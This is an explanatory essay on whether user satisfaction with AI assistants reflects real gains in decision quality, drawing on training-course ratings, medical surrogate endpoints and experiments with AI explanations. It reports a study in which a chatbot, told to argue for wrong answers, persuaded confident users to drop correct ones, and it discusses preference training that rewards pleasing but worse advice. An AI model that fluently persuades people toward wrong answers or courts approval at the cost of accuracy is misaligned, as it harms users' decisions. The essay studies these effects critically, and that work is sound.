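# Whether users' satisfaction with AI assistance tracks real improvement in their decisions

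## What it means for satisfaction to track improvement

People often consult AI assistants such as ChatGPT when deciding things like whether a symptom needs a doctor, how to settle a quarrel, or which answer to a problem is right. The usual way to find out how well this works is to ask users whether they liked the assistant, trusted it, and found it helpful. Their answers are quick and easy to collect. Whether the assistant improved their decisions is a separate question, and answering it requires measuring an outcome and having something to compare it with.

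Suppose a student answers a physics question correctly and is almost certain of her answer. She then discusses it for a minute or two with a courteous chatbot that argues fluently for the other option. She switches and, unaware that she was right the first time, gives the chatbot a good rating. She is satisfied, but her answer is worse than the one she would have given alone.

The student is invented, but Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, put several hundred undergraduates in much the same position. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability alone, then discussed five of them with an assistant running on GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In one experiment, the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the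 most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued against that answer. Among participants who never learned the right answers along the way, an assistant that had already been wrong four times persuaded 48% to abandon their correct answer. One that had been right four times persuaded 38%, and the difference could be due to chance.

Their ratings were not much of a warning. In another of the experiments without feedback, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in real life. They gave 3.9 out of 7 to the assistant that had given four wrong answers and 4.5 to the one that had given four right answers, again a gap that could be chance. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the scores were 2.5 and 4.1. So ratings can reflect quality, provided that users find out how the advice turned out. But 3.9 is a lukewarm score,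 and these assistants were instructed to mislead, unlike ordinary ones. The experiments show that users like the student can exist, but not how common they are.

The question matters beyond product surveys because developers train assistants partly on human preferences. People judge which of two responses is better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If people sometimes prefer advice that leaves them worse off, this training can produce more such advice.

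### Terms

*Satisfaction* here means how favourably a user judges the assistance in a survey or rating. *Trust* is the user's stated belief that the assistant is dependable. *Reliance* is what the user does with the advice: accepting, changing or rejecting it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and point out that each can occur without the other. A person may trust a system merely because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no choice.

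*Overreliance* is accepting advice that is wrong, so unlike the previous two terms, it depends on whether the advice was good. *Decision quality* is how good a decision is by a standard other than the user's own impression, such as a correct answer or a later outcome. Such a standard is easy to find for a physics question but may not exist for a career move or a quarrel, so evidence about those decisions is harder to get. *Improvement* is decision quality with the assistance minus decision quality without it or with a stated alternative.

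Overreliance and a loss of decision quality are easy to run together. Someone who starts with a wrong answer and accepts wrong advice has over-relied, but is no worse off than before. Raees and Papangelis lay out the eight possible combinations of a right or wrong first decision, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final decision. In four of the eight the user ends up where they began. For decisions that are simply right or wrong, then, only the changes count:

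improvement = share of users who go from wrong to right − share who go from right to wrong

People can therefore rely heavily on an assistant without making better decisions. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the last question was one that participants felt unsure about. The assistant always disagreed with them and persuaded them 79% of the time. Their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Judged only by participants' confidence, the assistant would have looked successful. The design made this lack of improvement likely, because the assistant argued for the right answer with only about half of the participants, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

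For this reason, Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on advice when they should. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI advice, measures what participants thought of the AI separately from how their decisions changed.

### Why improvement needs a comparison

Researchers can observe what a user decided with an assistant, but they have to estimate what the same user would have decided at the same moment without it.

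One method is to have people decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review did this. But committing to an answer may change how a person treats the advice. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, cite earlier work in which people with computer advice did best when they had to make their own preliminary decision. An experiment that asks for a first answer may therefore overstate how much the assistant helps in ordinary use, where most people ask without deciding first.

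The other method is to assign some people at random to work without the assistant. In the main experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants judged from photographs whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage. Those without AI were right 46% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw an AI's recommendations. The 72% alone would have meant little, because nobody would have known how hard the meals were to judge. Random assignment measures only the average improvement of a group, not the improvement of any one person.

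A group without advice can also show that advice had little effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity, after talking it over with an AI, another person or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's. Average donations were £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 after none, and no difference between the groups was statistically reliable. Without the no-advice group, the experiment would have shown which adviser people preferred, but not whether either adviser changed how much they gave. The evidence for no effect is fairly weak, since the data favoured "no difference" between AI advice and no advice by only about 2.4 to 1. The experiment also can't show whether advice improved decisions, because there is no correct amount to donate.

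Whether an assistant improves decisions also depends on what it is compared with. People who use it might decide better than they would by guessing unaided, but worse than they would after a web search or a conversation with a nurse. A claim that an assistant improved decisions is therefore incomplete unless it names the alternative.

### Three questions in one

"Does satisfaction track improvement?" can stand for at least three questions:

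- Do the more satisfied users of one assistant decide better than its less satisfied users?
- Does the better-liked of two assistants produce better decisions?
- Does a high rating mark the conversations that helped?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use an early measurement, a *surrogate*, in place of an outcome that takes years to observe. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) describe a breast cancer measure that was a good guide to which patients would do well but close to useless for choosing between treatments. The measure was whether the surgeon found no tumour left in patients who had received drugs before surgery. Across 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, those whose tumour had vanished had relapses or other such events at less than half the rate of the rest (a hazard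 ratio of 0.44). But the effect of a treatment on the rate of vanished tumours accounted for only 3% of the variation in its effect on survival without such events.

One explanation from Buyse and colleagues is that some patients have milder disease, which improves both the early measurement and the later outcome whatever the drug does. Similarly, a user who knows the subject asks an assistant sharper questions, gets more satisfying replies and decides well, but would have decided well without the assistant.

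Surrogates do not always fail like this. In eight trials of another kind of breast cancer treatment, with 21,480 patients in total, effects on survival without disease accounted for 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival. Patients' individual records looked encouraging in both cases, so nobody could have predicted the difference from them. Finding it required many trials that each measured both outcomes. The equivalent for AI would be a collection of experiments that each compare assistants on both users' satisfaction and the quality of their decisions.

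### A worked example with two assistants

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers randomly assign 200 people to assistant A, 200 to assistant B and 200 to no assistant. A is warm and reassuring but makes more mistakes than B, which is curt. Half the people in each group already know the subject. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and everyone in a cell of the table gives the same rating to keep the arithmetic simple.

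| Users | Rating of A | Correct with A | Rating of B | Correct with B | Correct with no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the subject | 4.7 | 70% | 4.1 | 80% | 75% |
| New to the subject | 4.1 | 50% | 3.5 | 60% | 55% |
| All | 4.4 | 60% | 3.8 | 70% | 65% |

Among the users of each assistant, the more satisfied ones decide better, with a correlation of about 0.2 between rating and correctness. But A's users give higher ratings on average and make worse decisions than B's. Compared with working alone, A lowers accuracy by five percentage points and B raises it by five. Pooling the two groups hides this problem because the overall correlation is still slightly positive, at about 0.07. A manager who saw only that figure might treat ratings as a weak but usable guide, and would pick A.

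Conversations with A rated 4.7 ended in a correct decision more often than those rated 4.1, but they did not help users more. In both rows of the table, A's users did five points worse than similar people with no assistant, so the higher ratings came from people who would have done fairly well anyway.

The gap in ratings is plausible. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 for an assistant with an "objective" persona and 4.41 for the baseline assistant.

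Statisticians call this pattern the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the true outcome, but makes the true outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug for irregular heart rhythms. It was approved because it reduced these rhythms, and patients who had them died of heart disease more often. Later trials found that the drug raised the risk of cardiac death.

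They list three ways in which the paradox can arise, and the table shows two of them. Knowledge of the subject raises both ratings and accuracy, so the two go together even if satisfaction contributes nothing to good decisions. A's mistakes also harm decisions directly, rather than through their effect on satisfaction. The third way is that the treatment improves the surrogate in some people and the outcome in others. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (2023) gives a commercial example in which a change to a streaming service greatly increases viewing among subscribers who would hardly ever cancel and slightly reduces it among those close to cancelling. Total viewing rises, but the service loses subscribers. An assistant could likewise delight people who needed no help and put off those who did. *PROXIMA* (2026), which proposes a way to score stand-in measures for product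 experiments, therefore checks separate groups of users, because a measure that works on average can give the wrong direction of effect in some groups.

### How much a correlation is worth

Much of the evidence on satisfaction comes as a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one). The number is hard to picture. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, offered a translation. Draw two options at random. If rating and quality are jointly normal, meaning roughly that they follow a two-dimensional bell curve, then the higher-rated option is also the better one with probability

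P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. At r = 0 this is a coin toss. At r = 0.2 it is about 56%, and at r = 0.5 about 67%. Reaching 80% takes a correlation of 0.8, by the table in Wuensch (2015), *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*. The standard example is height. Fathers' and sons' heights correlate at about 0.4, so the taller of two fathers has the taller son 63% of the time. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, show that 63% is also the chance that a father of above-average height has a son of above-average height.

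The formula comes from geometry. When one option's scores are subtracted from the other's, the differences in rating and quality are again jointly normal with correlation r. After rescaling, if the rating difference is x, the quality difference is rx + √(1 − r²)·z, where z is variation unrelated to the rating. The point (x, z) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and the two differences share a sign over an angle of π + 2 arcsin(r), so P is that angle divided by 2π.

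In the breast cancer figures, 3% of variation corresponds to r of about 0.17 if the relation is positive and roughly normal. Of two treatments, the one that made more tumours vanish would then be the better one about 56% of the time, or anywhere from 50% to 67% given the uncertainty around the 3%. With the 85% found in the other set of trials, it would be the better one about 87% of the time.

These probabilities are for pairs of options drawn at random, and many such pairs will have nearly equal ratings. A wide gap in ratings is stronger evidence that the higher-rated option is better, but not much stronger when the correlation is low. With r = 0.2 and two options two standard deviations apart in rating, the higher-rated one is better about 61% of the time.

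The correlation must also be measured across assistants if it is used to choose between them, but studies more often report one measured across the users of a single assistant. In the worked example, the correlation across users is about 0.2 for both A and B. Someone who put 0.2 into the formula would expect the better-liked assistant to be the better one 56% of the time, and would therefore choose the one that makes people's decisions worse.

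## Training courses: do people who like a course learn more from it?

Employers and universities were comparing satisfaction with measured progress long before AI assistants existed. At the end of a course, trainees usually fill in a form about whether they enjoyed it and found it useful. Sometimes the organisers also test them, or check later how well they do their jobs. Researchers have collected enough data of both kinds on the same trainees to work out how closely the ratings match the results.

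Most of this research uses a scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick, an American writer on training, published in 1959 and 1960. It sorts course evaluations into four levels. *Reactions* are what trainees think of the course. *Training Theory Program Design and Evaluation* (2024), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, counts both enjoyment and perceived usefulness as reactions. *Learning* is what trainees know or can do at the end. *Behaviour* is what they do at work afterwards, and *results* are what the organisation gains, such as higher productivity or lower costs. For a course on handling hazardous materials, the four might be measured with a questionnaire, an exam, a supervisor's observations and the number of accidents.

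The numbered levels can be read as a chain in which trainees who like a course learn more, those who learn more work better, and the organisation benefits. If that were so, the questionnaire could replace measurements of the later levels, which are harder to make. Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues (1998), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria*, cite industry data from the mid-1990s showing that companies collected reactions for over 90% of courses, tested learning in about a third and checked behaviour at work in about a tenth.

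### Enjoying a course and finding it useful

To see whether the chain holds, Alliger and colleagues pooled 111 correlations between measures from 34 studies. They separated *affective reactions*, meaning how much trainees enjoyed the training, from *utility reactions*, meaning how useful they found it. Utility questions asked, for example, whether the training was relevant to the job or would help the trainee do it. Studies that combined both kinds of question in one score formed a third group. The table gives the average correlations, with the number of correlations behind each average in brackets.

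| Trainees' reaction | Knowledge test straight after | Skill shown at the end of training | Performance on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (affective) | 0.02 (11) | 0.03 (9) | 0.07 (6) |
| Usefulness (utility) | 0.26 (6) | 0.03 (3) | 0.18 (3) |
| Both in one score | 0.14 (6) | 0.12 (8) | 0.21 (9) |

Trainees' enjoyment of a course barely predicted how much they learned. By the formula in the previous section, if we picked two trainees at random, the one who enjoyed the course more would have the better test score 51% of the time. The one who found it more useful would have the better score 58% of the time. In a few studies that tested knowledge again later, the average correlation between reactions of any kind and those later scores was about 0.04.

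More surprisingly, perceived usefulness predicted performance on the job slightly better than knowledge tests did, with a correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for tests taken immediately and 0.08 for tests taken later. Alliger and colleagues suggest that trainees know what conditions they will return to at work. A trainee whose manager will never allow the new method can report that the course was no use to her, while her test score shows only that she understood it. This is an argument for asking people, who know things about their own situation that an examiner doesn't. But the 0.18 is an average of only three correlations. Scores that mixed enjoyment with usefulness also predicted performance slightly better than usefulness alone, which is odd if enjoyment adds nothing, and suggests that the figures are too rough to rank closely.

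Some of the weakness may also come from mismatched questions, as when a form asks about the whole course but the test covers one procedure. When both measures closely matched the content of the training, they correlated at 0.16 on average, compared with 0.04 when only one did. Most of the loosely matched measures were reactions, though, so this partly repeats the same finding.

These correlations also concern what trainees knew after the course, not how much of it they owed to the course.

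### What the forms mostly measure

*A review and meta-analysis of the nomological network of trainee reactions* (Sitzmann, Brown and colleagues, 2008) found that reactions, which are only weakly related to learning, mainly reflect features of the course. The instructor's style had the strongest correlation with reactions, at 0.66, followed by the amount of human interaction, at 0.56. QIC-WD's *Trainee Reactions*, a 2022 summary of this research for child welfare agencies, lists making eye contact, calling people by name, telling personal stories and using humour as examples of the style trainees like. Ratings also depend on the trainee's personality, with anxious people giving lower ratings and agreeable people higher ones.

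According to QIC-WD, the same meta-analysis found that reactions had a modest relation to knowledge measured right after training and none to knowledge measured later. It found no difference between affective and utility reactions in how well they tracked learning, so it did not confirm the large advantage that asking about usefulness seemed to have in the earlier figures for immediate learning. The advantage has been more consistent for performance on the job. QIC-WD reports that a 2010 meta-analysis by Blume and colleagues again found a modest relation for utility reactions and none for affective ones.

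The two kinds of question may not differ much, in part because people who like a course tend to rate it higher on everything. Brown's *An examination of the structure and nomological network of trainee reactions* found that overall satisfaction accounted for the links between trainees' ratings of enjoyment, relevance and technology. In a second study, 97 undergraduates received the same lecture through one of three randomly assigned technologies, and their reactions depended partly on the technology.

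One argument for these forms is that reactions predict motivation. In the 2008 meta-analysis by Sitzmann and colleagues, trainees with more favourable reactions had larger increases over the course in motivation (a standardised coefficient of 0.51) and in self-efficacy, meaning confidence that they could do the task (0.24). QIC-WD notes that self-efficacy predicts learning and later use of the training at work. A course that people hate may therefore do harm that a test on the last day would not show.

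This is a good reason to collect reactions, but a weaker reason to use them in place of tests. If reactions affect learning only through motivation, and each of the two links has a strength of 0.5, the overall link between reactions and learning has a strength of only 0.25. And if liking a course did lead people to keep studying, we would expect reactions to predict later knowledge better than immediate knowledge, but the evidence suggests the opposite.

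Another option is to ask trainees how much they know instead of whether they were satisfied. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues, 2010) pooled 222 samples with 41,237 learners, three quarters of them university students. Self-assessments correlated with measured learning at 0.34, higher than reactions did, but they correlated with motivation at 0.59. Even when learners practised judging themselves and got feedback, their judgements correlated less with learning than with motivation. Trainees who say they learned a lot may therefore be partly reporting their motivation.

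People seem to be rather better at judging their ability in languages. A more recent synthesis, *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, reports a correlation of 0.47 between self-rated and measured ability across 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants. Everyday life may help, since learners soon notice when they can't follow a conversation. But judging one's ability is different from judging how much a course improved it, since a fluent speaker can correctly report being fluent after a course that taught her nothing.

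### Do better-liked teachers teach more?

As with the two assistants in the worked example, correlations among trainees do not show which of two courses an employer should buy. Large university courses allow a more direct comparison because they are often split into sections with different instructors but the same outline and exam. If students learn more from instructors they rate highly, sections with higher average ratings should have higher average exam scores.

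For decades, the accepted view was that people learn more from courses they like. A 1981 meta-analysis by Peter Cohen put the correlation between instructors' ratings and their students' exam results at 0.43. With that correlation, the better-rated of two instructors would have the better exam results about 64% of the time. Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez reanalyzed Cohen's data in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (2017) and found that small studies had inflated the figure.

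The smallest studies provided little evidence. Two studies of introductory psychology from 1953, each with five sections, found correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. The largest study in the collection, with 190 sections, found 0.04. With five sections, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, while with a hundred sections 0.2 is enough. If journals prefer significant results in the expected direction, the small studies they publish will tend to have very large positive correlations, and a simple average of published studies will be too high.

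In their own meta-analysis of 97 studies, Uttl and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.23, which fell to 0.12 when they corrected for this problem. Most of the studies had not adjusted for differences between sections in students' prior knowledge or ability. In the 34 that had, the average was 0.16 before the correction and −0.06 after it, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.07. A lower figure makes sense in these studies, because a section full of strong students may score well and be pleased with its instructor, whatever the instructor contributed.

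Uttl and colleagues conclude that students do not learn more from highly rated professors. That may be a little too firm, because methods of correcting for small studies give different answers, and students were rarely assigned to sections at random. Among studies that adjusted for prior ability and had at least 30 sections, the correlation between ratings and learning is 0.08. At that correlation, the better-rated of two instructors would be the more effective one only about 53% of the time. An exam shared across sections may also miss other benefits of good teaching, such as an interest in the subject.

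Comparing ratings across subjects is probably even worse. In earlier work by the same group, fewer than 10 of 340 students said they were very interested in taking any statistics course, while nearly half said they were very interested in abnormal psychology. Statistics instructors therefore start with less interested students, and prior interest is among the strongest predictors of ratings.

### An experiment in which students felt they learned less

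A correlation near zero could mean that liking a course and learning from it are unrelated, but it could also hide cases where a change to the teaching improves one and harms the other. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, looked for such a case in two introductory physics courses at Harvard.

In the twelfth week of each course, the researchers randomly divided the students into two groups for two consecutive classes. In the first class, one group had a polished lecture in which the instructor solved sample problems while students listened and filled in the answers. The other group first tried the same problems together while the instructor went round asking questions, and then received the same solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class, so all 149 students experienced both. Both groups used the same slides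 and handouts, and the person who wrote the tests had not seen these materials.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class, which puts the average student there above roughly two thirds of those who heard the lecture. But their *feeling of learning*, measured with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", was 0.56 standard deviations lower. They were also more inclined to want all their physics courses taught like the lecture, so a department that chose between the two methods by asking students would have chosen the one that taught them less.

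Deslauriers and colleagues think that students mistook the effort of the active class for a sign that it wasn't working. In interviews, 15 of 17 students described the active class as disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Students who thought the instructor was effective, by which they mostly meant clear, organised and smooth, felt they had learned about half a standard deviation more. Once the researchers accounted for opinions of the instructor, the teaching method no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned.

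An earlier laboratory experiment isolated the effect of a lecturer's smooth delivery. Students watched a five-minute video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. Those who saw the awkward lecturer expected to remember less, but remembered just as much.

Beginners may be especially prone to this mistake because judging an explanation takes some of the same knowledge as understanding it. In the physics classes, the feeling of learning matched test scores more closely among students who started with a better grasp of mechanics, though the statistical evidence for this was only moderate.

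Students' attitudes toward active classes can apparently change. Near the start of a later course, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk about why these classes work and why they can feel unproductive. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said they felt better about the method, and 75% said the talk had helped. These figures have no comparison group that didn't hear the talk, so some of the change may have come from getting used to the classes. The students' answers are also a kind of satisfaction rating.

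*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, a survey comparison, partly supports this. In classes with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The classes may have differed in other ways, and the result covers only how much students felt they had learned.

An experiment with medical students had a different result. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) used much the same design with 146 second-year students, who had one interactive session and one lecture on either high blood pressure or reading electrocardiograms. The students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher after the interactive session than after the lecture, and their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations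 higher, so their preference would have led them to the better method.

The difference may come from how hard the sessions felt. The medical students discussed each multiple-choice question for a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer, and they had worked in teams on their course the year before. The physics students had to work on problems they did not know how to solve, in a format that was newer to them. This is a guess, because the experiments also differed in subject, students and length of class. But it fits the idea that people rate teaching lower because it feels like a struggle, not merely because they have to take part.

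Even here, students' feeling of learning was a poor guide to who had benefited. Among students with above-average grades from the previous year, the interactive session raised test scores by only 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, yet those students felt they had learned about half a standard deviation more. Students with lower grades got nearly all the measured benefit, but their feeling of learning did not rise by reliably more than the other students' did.

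### From courses to assistants

Like an instructor, an AI assistant explains things to people who often can't check them. Trainees' ratings depend heavily on the instructor's manner, so users' ratings of an assistant may depend on its manner too. A chatbot can give a clear, friendly explanation of a wrong answer as easily as of a right one, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

The training research also suggests that asking whether the help was useful for a particular purpose is probably better than asking whether people enjoyed it, though the evidence is mixed. The timing of the question may matter more. Alliger and colleagues recommend research on collecting reactions one, three or six months after a course, when trainees have found out whether they could use what they learned. Similarly, participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments rated good and bad assistants very differently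 once they had seen the correct answers.

But a course is meant to make people perform better later, on their own, so a student who copies a perfect solution has gained little from it. Someone who consults an assistant often just wants to get the present decision right. If a traveller asks which of two trains will make a connection and gets the correct answer, her lack of effort is not a warning sign, and it hardly matters what she remembers a month later. The findings about effort and delayed knowledge therefore apply most directly when people use an assistant to learn, or when they will sometimes have to decide without it.

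A trainee who leaves a course feeling motivated may practise and improve, but a motivated user of an AI assistant may just come back to it, which improves their later decisions only if its advice is good.

For these reasons, the correlations from training courses can't replace the missing correlations for AI assistance. Users of an assistant could be worse judges than trainees, since many never find out whether the advice was right. They could also be better judges when the outcome is quick and obvious, as when code runs or crashes, whereas trainees usually fill in the feedback form before they have had a chance to use anything they learned.

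## AI explanations: more acceptance without more accuracy

The training studies compared people's opinions of a course with what they learned from it. Experiments on AI explanations allow a similar comparison for AI advice. In a typical experiment, all participants see the same AI recommendations, but only some also see reasons for them. A reliable difference in ratings or accuracy between the groups should therefore come from the explanations.

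Designers add explanations in the hope that users will be able to tell good advice from bad. A doctor who sees only the label "low risk" can do little but accept or reject it. If she also sees the reasons, she may notice one that makes no sense. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) mentions a medical case in which an explanation of how a model worked led experts to suspect that it wrongly treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia.

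That explanation described the whole model, but most experiments test explanations of single recommendations, which people read, or skip, just before they decide. If such an explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong, they should accept more of the right advice, less of the wrong advice, or both. If they accept more of all advice, right or wrong, the explanation has persuaded them without helping them judge it.

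### An AI about as accurate as its users

By 2021, several experiments had found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all of them the AI was much more accurate than the participants, who would have scored higher still by letting it decide everything. To test whether explanations help when people and the AI can correct each other's mistakes, they chose questions on which the AI did about as well as an average participant.

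The study involved 1,626 online workers and three tasks. In two of the tasks, workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or mostly negative. The AI judged 84% of the 50 reviews in each set correctly. People working alone in a pilot study judged 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews correctly. The third task was 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI got 65% of these right, and people in the pilot got 67%.

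In the main study, some participants worked alone and others saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most supported the AI's answer. For logic questions, it was a human-written argument of one or two sentences. One version supported only the AI's answer, and another also supported its second choice. A third, *adaptive* version included the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low. For reviews, the adaptive version used either highlights generated by software or phrases that a researcher picked by hand. Participants judging reviews learned after each one whether they were right. They earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI because it scored 84%.

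On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, which was also better than the AI's own 84%. The same help raised scores by about 2% on the book task and 20% on the logic task, relative to working alone. But adding an explanation did not reliably improve scores further on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, people who also saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer scored 88%.

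These averages combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more willing to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, because people did about 5% better with the explanation when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to be wary of the AI on this task because most of its mistakes were easy to spot.

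The adaptive version came closest to what designers hope for, because people accepted the AI's answer less often when its confidence was low and they saw both sides. But their accuracy did not reliably improve, perhaps because someone who doubts the AI still has to work out the right answer, and because the AI sometimes made mistakes with high confidence.

### What more acceptance does to accuracy

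A little arithmetic shows why an explanation that only persuades people can look helpful in one experiment and useless in another. Suppose a user accepts the AI's advice with probability *a*, whether or not it is right, and otherwise relies on her own answer. Then

accuracy = *a* × AI accuracy + (1 − *a*) × own accuracy

Now suppose that an explanation raises *a* from 0.6 to 0.8 and does nothing else.

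| AI's accuracy | User's own accuracy | Result when *a* = 0.6 | Result when *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 76% | 78% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 70% | 64% | 62% |

The same explanation raises accuracy in the first row, leaves it unchanged in the second and lowers it in the third. In general, the change in accuracy is the increase in *a* multiplied by the difference between the AI's accuracy and the user's, which is negative when the AI is less accurate.

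The earlier experiments that Bansal and colleagues reviewed resemble the first row, but with much larger gaps between the AI's accuracy and that of people working alone. In one, participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time. With a gap of 36 points, every ten-point rise in blind acceptance adds 3.6 points of accuracy. An explanation could therefore raise scores just by making people accept more of the AI's answers, so higher scores alone don't show whether it helped them notice mistakes.

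The formula gives a weighted average, so its result can't exceed the higher of the two accuracies. Yet people judging beer reviews with the AI's help scored 89%, though neither they nor the AI reached 85% alone. They must have accepted the AI's advice more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

To include this, suppose that the user and the AI are each right 70% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated. If she accepts 90% of the right advice and only 40% of the wrong advice, her accuracy is

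0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7) + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 80.5%

The first term covers the questions the AI gets right, where she either accepts its answer or finds the right one herself. The second covers the questions it gets wrong, where she has to reject its answer and find the right one herself. Suppose an explanation raises her acceptance of both right and wrong advice by ten percentage points, to 100% and 50%. Her accuracy stays at 80.5%, because her gains on the first kind of question equal her losses on the second. Much the same happened with the beer reviews and logic questions.

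If the user and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, the user has less to gain from the AI's advice. People can also give too much weight to advice that repeats what they already know. According to WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026), which describes an MIT study, even a very capable assistant won't improve people's accuracy, and may reduce it, if they don't realise that its advice repeats what they already know.

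As AI systems become more accurate than their users at more tasks, more real decisions will resemble the first row of the table. Accepting more advice will then usually improve decisions, even if users get no better at catching the errors the AI still makes.

### Evidence from other experiments

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked each of 300 people to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and an if-then rule explaining it.

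The AI predicted income correctly about 84% of the time, and its predictions made people more accurate. It predicted reoffending correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 64% for people alone, and its predictions made no reliable difference to their accuracy. This fits the formula, since accepting every prediction about reoffending would have raised accuracy by only about five percentage points. Explanations did not reliably add to accuracy in either task. Without a group that saw predictions but no explanations, the experiment would have seemed to show that explanations improve decisions about income.

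In this experiment, unlike those by Bansal and colleagues, the rules did not increase acceptance either. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but the rules did not make them better at telling the difference or more confident. So explanations don't always persuade people, and whether they do may depend on their form.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither an explanation from the AI nor a statement of its confidence made a significant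 difference to this result. The results varied widely between experiments, so the analysis could have missed a modest benefit from some kinds of explanation.

Who was better at the task mattered more. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same study. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, while people identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for explanations meant for beginners, who need the most help and may be the least able to judge whether the reasons are good.

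### People preferred explanations that hid mistakes

These experiments don't show whether people's opinions of an explanation reflect how much it helps. The nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues compared opinions and accuracy directly. People judged the fat content of meals from photographs, aided by a simulated AI that was right about three quarters of the time.

Participants who received explanations saw two kinds. One listed the main ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised, and the other showed four photographs of meals that the AI had identified as similar. Most people preferred the ingredient list (63%), trusted it more (65%) and found it more helpful (68%). Overall accuracy was about the same with both. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the ingredient list.

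One of the AI's mistakes, identifying churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, suggests why. Someone who compares the meal with four photographs of similar meals might notice that something is wrong, but a list of ingredients can look more authoritative. One participant in a follow-up study reasoned that if the AI recognised a steak, it probably knew more than they did about the fat in steak.

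Yet in this experiment, both accuracy and ratings were higher when people saw an explanation. People who saw either kind were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the recommendation. They also trusted the AI more (3.56 out of 5, compared with 3.17) and found it more helpful (3.78, compared with 3.26). Between the two kinds of explanation, though, ratings were higher for the one that made errors harder to catch. The six-point gain in accuracy may have come from persuasion alone. The AI was far more accurate than people working alone, who scored 46%, so about 20 percentage points more blind acceptance would have been enough to produce the gain.

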